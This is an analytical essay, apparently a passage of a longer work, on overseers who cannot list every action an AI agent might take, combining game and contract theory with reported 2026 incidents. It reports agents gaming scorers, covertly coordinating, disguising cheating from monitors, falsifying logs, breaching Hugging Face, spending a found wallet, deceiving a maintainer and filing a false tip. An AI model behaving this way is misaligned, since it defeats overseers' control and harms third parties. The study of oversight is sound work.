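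Two accounts appeared in August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service for downloading software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet and found login credentials that other people had left exposed there. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems.

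Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, which was enough to get a perfect score without attacking anyone. But their instructions warned that any method other than the named vulnerability would fail, and they had concluded from reading the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would check their transcripts for the method they used. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Unlike the follower in a Stackelberg game, these agents responded to a stricter rule than the one in force. The threatened penalty for one kind of cheating led them to look for ways to disguise it, and that search led them towards the scoring itself.

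OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The second explanation fits the sequence of events better, because agents that could already calculate their flags had little use for stolen ones. Wijk and colleagues had also read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, though mostly through AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

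The accounts are also hard to reconcile on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. All the falsifications they found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, though it may be describing a different set of runs. In the cases both accounts describe, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Neither account reports much sign of attempts to fool humans.

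Many of the tasks in OpenAI's tests were impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In the repair example, if an honest repair can never work, attempting it gives the AI a payoff of −20. Under the quarter share, doing nothing still gives 0 and the free patch still gives 2.5, so the AI patches. A larger share would only make the patch more attractive. OpenAI's action model had the reverse of an unlisted action, because it listed solving the task as intended, which the agents could not do for some tasks. On those tasks, no honest action could compete with the unlisted ones.

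### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's chronology shows that its staff did not all make the same mistake, and that the mistake changed over time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it suggests about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in the download service | Unaware, or thought it unlikely |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access | At least one team is now aware |
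| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that it need not stop | Thought serious harm unlikely |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, close the gaps they know of and resume testing | Thought it blocked |
| 8 July | Agents find another gap and build a new message board | The block had failed |

The evidence clearly favours "thought blocked" for internet access. OpenAI had considered unauthorized connections, since it designed its controls to prevent them. It restarted the tests after repairing the first gap, without knowing that a second gap left another route open.

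The message board is harder to classify because the overseer here is an organization. One team saw it in May, and responders recognized it in June. Yet OpenAI writes that its existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. One employee can therefore know about an action that the person who sets the rule has not considered. Missing warning signs and failing to act on them are different mistakes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes both to the company.

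OpenAI describes a joint attack by hundreds of agents on another company as the first known case of its kind. That description fits whether nobody had thought of such an attack or somebody had thought of it and dismissed it, and the published evidence does not show which happened.

OpenAI had also been rewarding some of this behaviour without realizing it. When it reviewed its training records, it found an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using an interface that couldn't set the time. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. Both cheating and attempts to probe the surroundings became more common in the training runs that led to the main model in the incident. These actions were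 unlisted when the agents first found them, but the rule rewarded them anyway, which made them more likely.

### When internet access was permitted

AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. It had run seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks, to compare the networks as tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

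Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single connected effort.

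None of the agents escaped from a sealed environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, so "thought blocked" describes its mistake poorly. Internet access was on AISI's list, but its harmful use may not have been. AISI writes that it did not anticipate agents using the access to target real people, which could mean that nobody had thought of it. But it also writes that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, which means that it had considered some risk and thought it small. It had not told the agents to avoid such actions, partly because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well, so it was relying on the models' disposition with no barrier to stop them.

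The timing gives some further support to "thought unlikely". AISI published its analysis of cheating on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, and the analysis included the model that had run code on an outside service. So AISI knew that a model might use the open internet for an unintended purpose. It may still not have known that one would invent people to deceive a stranger, which it says it had never observed.

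As at OpenAI, difficult or broken tasks contributed to this behaviour. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so fixing the tasks would not have prevented all of it.

### Disclosures from autumn 2026

In October, OpenAI added four incidents from June to a public list that now has 19, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune. In one, a model needed to buy something for its task and paid with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, which the testers had not given it. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was permitted, then justified the payment on the grounds that the wallet's details were public. In another, a government website refused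 a model's request for data on hospital beds, and the model kept trying until it got around the refusal.

The operators of the hospital website had anticipated unauthorized downloads and believed such downloads were blocked. Nothing published so far shows whether the testers in the wallet case had considered that a model might spend a stranger's money.

Financiarul also describes an incident on 6 October in which the model assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them. An overseer who uses an AI as a grader therefore has to include the grader's possible actions in her action model too.

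On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Whoever forbade submitting the form must have thought of that action, so this was not a case of unawareness, but they must have expected the agent to obey. Cross's short account does not show what anyone had expected in the other two cases.

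### How the published cases were selected

These cases are not a fair sample of what AI systems do. In some, the researchers built the test to tempt the model. Lynch, who worked on an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the designers closed off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He adds that the model could still have accepted being replaced. The chess experiments also set winning against playing by the rules. Such tests can show that a model is willing to take an action once it is the best one left, but they provide little evidence of how often that situation arises.

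The incidents at OpenAI and AISI were accidents, but both organizations had switched off safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating AISI's figure of 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products.

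Further information is lost when incidents are reported publicly. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to figures in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), only 24% of these disclosures (about 14) fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. Even a full technical explanation may leave out what the overseer believed beforehand. For most public incidents, it is therefore unlikely that anyone can tell the three mistakes apart.

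Other biases make the problem look smaller than it is. OpenAI found three of its four newly listed June incidents only in August or September. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some attempts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a tool for searching old test transcripts for cheating. Such a search covers ordinary runs as well as striking ones, so it is a better basis for estimating a rate than a list of incidents, but it most easily finds the kinds of cheating that people already recognize. AISI estimated how much its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that humans had identified, so the estimate can't cover forms that no human has noticed. These counts are therefore most likely to leave out unlisted actions.

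### Whether capability brings more unlisted actions

AISI found no clear tendency for the more capable of its five models to cheat more often. One might expect such a tendency if capability widened the gap between the overseer's list of actions and the AI's real actions. AISI concludes that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including training meant to make it behave well, and not only on capability.

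Other evidence suggests an effect but has more than one explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reasoning training, but could not determine how much of the gaming in frontier models came from loopholes that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. OpenAI's finding that cheating rose during training is also ambiguous, because the models were becoming more capable while being rewarded for cheating. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Differences in training can't explain this result, because it compared agents running the same model, but agents that worked for longer also had more time to come across the board.

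Model size alone doesn't explain which agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and Sol for about 5%. We can't calculate each model's rate of participation from these shares without knowing how many agents it ran in total. OpenAI also describes the main model as highly persistent, and persistence may matter as much as skill when a model can't complete a task honestly.

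The rate of cheating could also stay constant while the set of unlisted actions grows. Looking up an answer and breaking into another company's servers each count as one cheating run, but a weaker model could not do the second. The message board is the clearest example of the set growing. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. No individual model had become more capable, so an overseer who listed only what one agent could do would have missed the actions that became possible when hundreds worked together.

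These studies don't measure what share of an AI's actions are missing from the overseer's list, because nobody wrote down that list before the AI acted. To test the claim directly, evaluators would have to record every way they expected a model to succeed or cheat, run models of different ability on the same tasks, and count the methods nobody had predicted. People would also need to read enough of the transcripts to notice methods that no monitor was set up to detect.

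## Reasoning about actions one cannot describe

An overseer who suspects that her list of actions is incomplete can add an entry for "something else", even though she doesn't know what the missing action is. Halpern and Rêgo do this with a virtual move, a placeholder that a player puts on her own game tree wherever she thinks somebody may have a move she is unaware of. She fills in as much as she can of what would follow, and if she has no idea, she guesses the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which explores the game to a certain depth and then scores the position instead of playing on to the end.

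The placeholder may not match anything real. A player can wrongly believe that her opponent has a hidden move, and even if she is right, its consequences may be very different from what she imagines. The modeller's own tree has no virtual moves because the modeller knows all the real ones. A player who expects to learn of new options can also put virtual moves at her own turns, and expecting them can give her a reason to delay a decision or look for them. In Halpern and Rêgo's military example, a country may be readier to make peace if it suspects that its enemy has new technology, even though it can't conceive of what that technology is.

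### Deploy-or-hold with a placeholder

In the deploy-or-hold game, the overseer gets 1 from holding the AI back and 3 from deploying it if it complies. Suppose she adds "something else" to the AI's moves and guesses that it would give her −5. She also has to guess what it would give the AI, because an AI that did better by complying would not take it. She guesses 2, compared with 1 for complying. She then adds an opening chance move that gives the AI this option with probability *p*. As with a known action that the AI may not have discovered, deploying gives her 3 − 8*p* on average, which is more than the 1 from holding only if *p* is below one quarter.

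With a known action, she could test whether the AI finds it and estimate the damage it would do. Here the probability and both payoffs are guesses about something she can't examine, and the answer is sensitive to them. If she changes only her own guessed payoff, the threshold moves a long way:

| Overseer's guessed payoff from "something else" | Deploying is better if its probability is below |
|---|---|
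| −1 | 1/2 |
| −5 | 1/4 |
| −17 | 1/10 |
| −197 | 1/100 |

A single bad placeholder also leaves out good surprises, such as the better repair in the earlier example. Halpern and Rêgo allow several virtual moves at the same point, so the overseer could add a good one worth 5 to her. If she gives the good and bad surprises a probability of 0.3 each, deploying is worth 1.2 and she should deploy, even though the probability of the bad surprise is now above the old threshold of one quarter.

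### Where the probability could come from

The most direct approach, often called a catch-all, is to treat "something else" as one more event with its own probability and value. Karni and Vierø (2016) base this approach on choices, supposing that people who expect to learn things they can't yet imagine will show this in their decisions. Their axioms describe when an observer can interpret those decisions as maximizing expected utility, with a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences that may not exist. For instance, an overseer acts as if she had a catch-all when she pays to keep a shutdown option that isn't worth its price against any failure she can name.

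This is a good reason to think a catch-all can be coherent, but it gives the overseer little help in choosing *p*, because she can be just as consistent if she sets it at one in a million as at one in three.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, look for evidence that could support the suspicion that one is unaware of something. In their model, a player believes whatever is true in every course of play she considers possible, and she is aware of everything in those courses of play. She therefore can't deduce that there is something she is unaware of. She can only infer it by induction, either because she has been surprised before or because she sees that other people are unaware of things and has no reason to consider herself an exception. An AI developer whose agents have already found a gap in its network, and who has read about agents surprising another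 developer, has both kinds of evidence.

This evidence is enough to justify a placeholder but not to set its probability. Under Grant and Quiggin's definition, past experience supports a claim if the player believes the claim was once true and does not believe it was ever false. A player can never believe at the time that she is unaware of something, but she can recognize it later, so one surprise is enough. A surprise in one of 10,000 deployments supports the claim just as a surprise in every deployment would.

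She could go further and estimate *p* from past deployments. If 4 of her last 40 involved a harmful action that nobody had listed, she might set *p* at 0.1 and deploy. But the count includes only the such actions she noticed, and OpenAI discovered some of its June 2026 incidents months later. The count also comes from earlier systems, which may have had fewer actions available than the new one.

Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that induction about surprises could be paralysing if taken to an extreme, since the next decision might always bring another surprise. Under their "small world principle", a player may assume that she has thought of everything relevant if the rest of the game is simple enough. If she has always thought of the relevant possibilities at least *n* moves before they arose, she can trust her list of possibilities when no more than *n* moves remain. An overseer following this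 principle would prefer short tasks with few tools and frequent checks.

The weakness of this principle is that the overseer has to judge simplicity from the game as she sees it. Grant and Quiggin assume that becoming aware of more never makes a game look simpler, so an overseer who has missed most of what the AI can do is more likely to think she is in a small world. In deploy-or-hold, for example, the unaware overseer sees an AI with only one possible move, so the game looks very simple to her.

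### Precaution and its opposite

For larger worlds, Grant and Quiggin propose heuristics that exclude an option when there are inductive grounds to expect unforeseen consequences. One is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which assumes that there is a safe option with no surprises and excludes any option that an unforeseen event could make worse than the safe one. An overseer who treats holding as safe would therefore hold, without estimating *p*.

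However, whether the overseer is right to use the heuristic still depends on *p*. Grant and Quiggin judge a heuristic by whether someone who knew the full game would expect the player to do better with it than without it. By that standard, strong precaution is justified only if the option she would otherwise have chosen is worth less on average than the safe one. In deploy-or-hold, the true probability of the harmful action must therefore be above one quarter. The overseer can't check this without the full tree, but she can look at how well precaution has worked in similar cases.

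They suggest nearly the opposite heuristic for funding research, where unforeseen results are the goal. A funder chooses the most promising research project over a predictable development project, even if the research looks worse on current knowledge, as long as the expected loss stays within a fixed budget. This is justified if the unforeseen benefits exceed the budget on average and tend to be larger for projects that already look better.

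The overseer's problem partly resembles both, because an AI might find the better repair or the free patch. But an AI chooses an unlisted action because it serves the AI's objective, whereas nature has no objective that shapes what scientists discover. If the AI's objective differs much from the overseer's, she has less reason than a research funder to expect surprises to be good on average.

Grant and Quiggin give another example with this strategic element, in which a buyer and an owner negotiate over a firm. The buyer has never thought of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the firm's value, and the owner has never thought of a possible business opportunity that would increase it. Each therefore expects to gain from the sale, or at least not to lose. Grant and Quiggin recommend refusing the sale if induction suggests that the other party knows of something that would make it a loss. They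 argue that this would not rule out trade in general, because parties who see a real mutual benefit usually have no reason to think it would disappear if they knew more. By the same reasoning, an overseer should be wary of treating the AI's willingness to accept a rule as evidence that the rule is good for her, since the AI may accept it because of an action she hasn't thought of.

### Keeping the old odds after a discovery

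When the overseer discovers a missing action, she has to decide how to revise her existing probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) develops a theory for the opposite case, in which new possibilities appear and the person scales down the old ones, keeping their relative odds the same.

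In the repair example, the overseer thinks that an honest repair will work with probability 0.8 and fail with probability 0.2. Suppose she then learns of the free patch and assigns a 0.1 probability to the AI using it. Under reverse Bayesianism, her probabilities become 0.72 for an honest repair that works, 0.18 for one that fails and 0.1 for a patch. An honest repair is still four times as likely to work as to fail. The theory also covers new links between known actions and known consequences. Karni and Vierø point out that such a link can give a positive probability to an event that previously had none. For example, an overseer who already knew about patches might discover that they can pass her acceptance test.

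The rule is appealing because it lets the overseer keep what she has already learned. Finding out about patches doesn't always give her a reason to revise her estimate of how often honest repairs fail, and she would find it hard to plan if every surprise forced her to start again. The rule also helps her prepare for a surprise, because she knows how her existing probabilities will shrink to make room for it. But it doesn't determine how much probability to give the surprise, so the 0.1 still has to come from somewhere else.

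The rule also fails when the old estimates depended on the mistake. Li's urn, described earlier, is one such case, and the repair example can be another. Suppose the overseer's figure of 0.8 came from 100 past jobs, 80 of which succeeded. She now learns that 20 of the 100 were patches and that only 2 of those worked. Honest repairs therefore worked in 78 of 80 cases, so their odds of success are 39 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Keeping the old odds would leave her too pessimistic about honest repairs.

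A discovery can also show that something the overseer thought possible is impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to allow this. An overseer investigating how an agent reached the internet might find both a route she had never considered and proof that the route she had suspected was always closed.

### Caution without a single probability

The overseer could also require only that the probability be above zero, without choosing a number. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) add such a requirement to the method of eliminating strategies in rounds. At each decision, a player must give some positive probability to every strategy of the other players that survived the previous round and could have led to that point. They quote an anonymous reviewer's argument that players have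 little basis for dismissing anything if they haven't learned how others behave. The reviewer adds that caution is even more natural under unawareness, because an opponent may have reasons that the player can't yet see.

This gives the overseer less protection than it might seem, because the requirement covers only strategies that she can conceive of and that have not already been eliminated. If her tree contains only compliance, she can be perfectly prudent and still deploy. Adding the placeholder helps, but the result then depends on what she guesses the AI would get from it. If we suppose for simplicity that the AI definitely has the extra move, there are three possible results:

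| Overseer's guess about "something else" | What survives for the AI | What a prudent overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the AI more than compliance | Only "something else" | Holds |
| It gives the AI the same as compliance | Both | May deploy or hold |
| It gives the AI less than compliance | Only compliance | Deploys |

In the middle case, the overseer must give "something else" a positive probability, which could be one in a million or nine in ten. Prudence determines her choice only if she would otherwise be indifferent. If compliance were worth 1 to her, the same as holding, any chance of −5 would make her hold. When compliance is worth 3, she can accept a small chance of −5, but prudence doesn't determine how small that chance is.

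Caution can also conflict with the assumption that a surprising move probably had a sensible purpose. In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, a player can take a certain payoff of 6 or pass the turn to an opponent in one of two ways. The first also pays 6 if the opponent replies sensibly. The second pays more than 6 only if the opponent replies foolishly. An opponent who looks for the most rational explanation will assume that the player chose the first way. But a prudent player would never choose the first way, since it puts the 6 at risk for no possible gain, so an opponent who expects prudence will assume the second and reply differently. Heifetz and colleagues find both readings sensible and doubt that one definition can fully satisfy both. An overseer interpreting an AI's unexpected behaviour would have the same difficulty.

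They also show how a cautious person can get a biased view of what she has missed. A buyer knows that a product may be of high or low quality but has never thought of a further feature, which makes a good product better and a bad one worse. A seller whose product has the feature will mention it if the product is good, but will otherwise keep quiet and sell more than a fully aware buyer would have bought. An AI could similarly benefit from announcing its helpful unlisted actions and concealing the harmful ones. An overseer who estimated the value of "something else" from those announcements would be too optimistic.

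### When no precise number seems justified

Biased discovery is central to DiGiovanni's (2025) argument in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. The possibilities that occur to people depend on their interests, whom they happen to talk to and whether they are inclined to act. What they have found may therefore be a poor guide to what they have missed, and they don't know in which direction it misleads them. DiGiovanni concludes that no single probability or value for the catch-all is justified. He would instead consider every probability distribution consistent with the evidence, and call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. If neither option does, he treats the two as incomparable.

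If the overseer can justify only that *p* is between 0.05 and 0.2, deploying is worth between 1.4 and 2.6. Deploying is better than holding throughout that range, so she can deploy without choosing an exact value for *p*. If the range is 0.1 to 0.4, deploying is worth between −0.2 and 2.2, and the two options are incomparable.

The overseer might try to eliminate the catch-all by using categories that leave no gaps, such as "the AI stays inside its test network" and "it doesn't". DiGiovanni replies that such categories are still too broad to evaluate, because each contains possibilities that nobody has thought of. Even with every case covered, the overseer would not know how bad it would be if the AI got out.

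His argument is about people who want to compare the effects of their actions on the entire future, without favouring anyone. He accepts that estimates in more local problems can be precise enough that the remaining error doesn't change the decision. Repairing one machine is probably a local problem, but releasing a very capable AI to the public may not be. One of his own examples is research on AI control, meaning methods for using AI safely even if it is misaligned. He supposes that this research could do anything from lowering the chance of a future locked in by rogue AI by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. He made these figures up, and says so, because he thinks nobody can justify a narrower range.

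An overseer still has to deploy or hold, and knowing that the options are incomparable doesn't help her choose. Whether they are incomparable also depends on how wide a range of *p* she allows. If she considers only values below 0.2, deploying is better, but adding a single distribution with *p* at 0.3 makes the options incomparable. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who doubt that any plausible range for work on AI risk is wide enough to undermine the case for it. He thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire.

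She may be able to narrow the range by finding out more. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, in *Ambiguity and awareness*, also represent beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and in their model an increase in awareness generally shrinks the set. This supports searching for missing actions before deployment, even if the search can't find all of them. DiGiovanni's concern about biased discovery is a reason not to rely too heavily on such a search, because finding only certain kinds of action could leave her with a narrow but wrong range.

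### Why the worst case needs limits

If the overseer can't narrow the range enough, she might judge each rule by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it can give her across all the action sets she allows for. This avoids probabilities, but it doesn't work if she allows for any action at all.

Under any active rule, meaning one under which the AI does something, the AI would prefer some conceivable action that causes the overseer a loss, and that loss can be as large as she likes to imagine. If she raises the reward for honest work, she can imagine an action that gives the AI even more, and if she adds an approval step, she can imagine one that gets around it. Every active rule therefore has a worst-case guarantee of minus infinity, so she cannot use the worst case to choose between a carefully designed rule and one that lets the AI do whatever it likes.

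Holding, with its payoff of 1, is the only option that doesn't tie. It ranks first whether compliance is worth 3 or 3 million, so what she might gain from the AI has no effect on the comparison. This ranking depends on the AI being unable to act while she holds it back. If she also allows for unlimited harm from an AI in storage, holding ties with the other options.

A limit on the size of the loss helps the overseer choose between rules when the limit differs between them. An AI with a prepaid card can spend only what is on the card, so she can compare a card with 50 on it to one with 500 without listing anything the AI might buy. If every active rule could lose her at most 1,000, they all tie at −1,000. A limit on the loss is also useful together with a limit on probability. If "something else" can lose her at most 5 and its probability is at most 0.1, deploying guarantees her at least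 2.2.

Knowing the AI's preferences helps because the overseer can ignore harmful actions that the AI would have no reason to take. Carroll's model uses this knowledge to get a useful guarantee without a full list of actions. The model also requires a measurement that the AI can't falsify. A payment based on output gives no protection if the AI can change the recorded output, much as some chess-playing models changed the position on the board. Similarly, a pessimistic agent, an AI that itself plans for the worst case, needs some limit on the cases it considers.

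An enforceable boundary can work even if the overseer knows nothing about the AI's preferences. If the AI can't affect anything outside a test machine, the most she can lose is the machine and whatever is on it. Such a boundary is useful because it applies to every action, including those she can't describe. But she has to be right that the boundary holds, and an action she hasn't listed may get past it. OpenAI, for example, believed that its ExploitGym agents had no access to the internet. Similarly, the prepaid card limits her loss to 50 only if the AI can't borrow against it.

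## Reward rules that hold when the AI has unlisted actions

A reward rule can protect an overseer from actions she can't describe if it ties the AI's gain closely enough to her own. Carroll works out how much protection this gives. The overseer knows the AI can take the actions on her list, but it may also have any others, and she has no probabilities for those. She therefore compares reward rules by the payoff each one guarantees her, whatever else the AI can do. The analysis assumes that at least one listed action is worth more than it costs.

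### What a share of the output guarantees

Suppose the overseer pays the AI a share α of the output *y*. Take a listed action with expected output E[*y*] and cost *c*. The AI can earn αE[*y*] − *c* from it, so anything it does instead must earn it at least that much. Costs are never negative, so the expected payment for whatever it does must also be at least αE[*y*] − *c*. For each unit she pays the AI, the overseer keeps (1 − α)/α units. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

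(1 − α)/α × (αE[*y*] − *c*) = (1 − α)E[*y*] − ((1 − α)/α)*c*.

Nothing in this argument describes the unlisted actions. It uses only the AI's preference for them over something on the list.

In the repair example, an honest repair produces 80 on average and costs the AI 20. If the overseer pays the AI half of what it produces, the AI earns 20 after its cost. She gets 40 if her list of actions is complete. Because she keeps as much as she pays, she gets at least 20 on average from any unlisted action the AI prefers. With a quarter share, the AI is indifferent between the honest repair and doing nothing, and the overseer is guaranteed nothing.

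| Share paid to the AI | Overseer's payoff if the list is complete | Her payoff if the AI also has the free patch | Her guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 56 | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 48 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 32 | 18.7 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 20 | 13.3 |

The share with the best guarantee is √(*c*/E[*y*]), which is one half here. At that share, the worst unlisted action for the overseer is a free one that works with probability just above 0.4. It earns the AI slightly more than the honest repair and leaves the overseer with about 20. Carroll shows that the guarantee is the same even if she allows for only one unlisted action, as long as it could be any action.

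If she had known about the free patch, she could have offered a share slightly above 2/7, which is enough to make the AI prefer the honest repair and leaves her about 57. The half share leaves her 17 less, which she gives up because she doesn't know which action to guard against. That may be too much to give up if bad surprises are rare. Suppose an unlisted action, like the patch, would leave her 7.5 at a quarter share but wouldn't tempt the AI at a half share. The half share is then better on average than the quarter share only if the probability that the AI has such an action is above 38%.

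### Why a more complex rule does no better

A repair either works or fails, so any rule that pays nothing for failure is a share of the output. With more than two possible results, the overseer has more rules to choose from. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with results worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a greater effort at a cost of 2. Moderate effort produces 1 or 7 with equal probability, and greater effort produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. If the agent has no other actions, the best rule pays him 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. This rule gives the principal 3.5 on average, while no fixed share gives her more than 3.

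That rule does badly if the agent may have unlisted actions. He earns 0.5 from either kind of effort, but he would earn slightly more from an unlisted free gamble that produces 7 with a probability just above 1/6 and 0 otherwise. The principal would then get only about 0.67.

Carroll's proof shows how to turn any such rule into a share that is at least as good:

1. Plot the payment for each result against the result's value. The average value and average payment from any gamble then lie inside the shape that these points enclose.
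2. Find the gamble that is worst for the principal while still earning the agent as much as his best listed action. Draw a straight line through it that has no payment above it. In the example, the line goes from a payment of 0 for the worst result to 3 for the best.
3. Pay what the line prescribes, which here is 3/7 of every result. No payment has gone down, so the agent can earn at least as much from his listed actions as before. On the line, the principal's payoff rises in step with the agent's, so her guarantee can't fall.
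4. If the line starts above zero, remove the fixed payment. This saves money without changing the agent's choice.

In the example, the new rule also pays for a result worth 1. The agent's best listed action now earns him 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the principal's guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The best share, about 0.58, guarantees 1.07. Complicated rules lose their advantage because they pay too much for some results relative to their worth, and an unlisted action may produce those results.

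Carroll proves that the overseer can't improve the guarantee by offering several payment rules and letting the AI choose one. She could do better if she knew the AI's full set of actions before setting the share, but an AI that chooses a rule for its own benefit won't reveal enough about those actions to make that possible.

### Drawing the share at random

She can improve the guarantee by drawing the share at random and telling the AI the result before it acts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) finds the best way to do this. If *U*(α) is the most the AI can earn from its listed actions at share α, the best guarantee from a random share is the maximum of *U*(α)/(−ln(1 − α)). In the repair example, *U*(α) is 80α − 20 for any share above one quarter, so the maximum is about 30.6, compared with 20 for the best fixed share.

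To get this guarantee, the overseer draws a share at random between 0 and about 0.62, with larger shares somewhat more likely than smaller ones. About 30% of draws fall below one quarter, where the AI would rather do nothing than make an honest repair, and about 28% fall above one half.

Randomizing protects the overseer better against an incomplete list because no single unlisted action is the worst for every share. The free action that works with probability 0.4 beats the honest repair if the share is below one half but loses if the share is higher. The disadvantage is that the overseer gets 30.6 even if her list is complete, when a fixed half share would have given her 40.

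The AI has to see the draw before it acts. Otherwise it responds to the average share, which is about 0.36 in this example and guarantees only 15.5. The AI's set of actions also has to be fixed before the draw. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) derives the same random rule and notes that it has no advantage over a fixed share if an adversary can choose the unlisted actions after seeing the draw. This could matter for an AI that starts looking for loopholes only once it knows its reward, because what it finds may then depend on the draw.

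Kambhampati and colleagues show that the gain from randomizing, measured as a ratio, can be arbitrarily large when the known action costs almost as much as it produces. The overseer also has no reason to go back on an unfavourable draw, because every share in the range gives her the same payoff against the worst set of actions.

### Paying through a supervisor

Companies often buy AI work from a supplier that sets the AI's rewards itself. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, study a similar chain, in which a principal pays a supervisor and the supervisor pays an agent. Both payments depend only on output. They find that the best rule for the principal depends on what she knows about the supervisor's knowledge:

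| What the supervisor knows about the agent's actions | Does a fixed share give the principal the best guarantee? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| At least what the principal knows, and possibly more | Yes |
| Exactly what the principal knows | Not always |

In the paper's example for the last case, the agent has two known ways to work. One produces 75 at a cost of 32, and the other produces 105 at a cost of 50. The best fixed share of output to give the supervisor is two thirds, which guarantees the principal 5. If the principal instead pays the supervisor 70 for an output of 105 and nothing otherwise, the guarantee rises to 5.42. With a fixed share, the supervisor prefers to aim for the cheaper way of working, so she gives the agent weak incentives. When an output of 75 earns her nothing, she aims for 105 and pays the agent more, which also makes bad unlisted actions less tempting to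 him. This no longer works if the supervisor might know of other actions, because she could aim for one that produces 105 only occasionally.

Walton and Carroll identify two conditions that together make a fixed share the best rule. Under the first, richness, a principal who thinks some result possible must also allow for any other with the same average output and a higher average payment. Under the second, responsiveness, a change to the rule that raises or maintains the pay for everything the other side might have done must not make them switch to something whose pay did not rise. The supervisor in the example violates responsiveness. When the principal starts paying for an output of 75 as well, the supervisor weakens the agent's incentives, and the agent may then take actions he would have rejected before.

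Adding a supervisor can also lower the overseer's guarantee. Suppose the overseer in the repair example pays the AI through a supervisor who knows no more than she does and also plans for the worst case. Her best choice is then to give the supervisor about 53% of the output. The supervisor passes on roughly 69% of that, so the AI gets about 36% of the output and earns only about 9 from an honest repair. A free action that produces 25 on average is enough to make the AI abandon the repair, and the overseer's guarantee falls from 20 to about 11.8.

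### When the AI can keep trying

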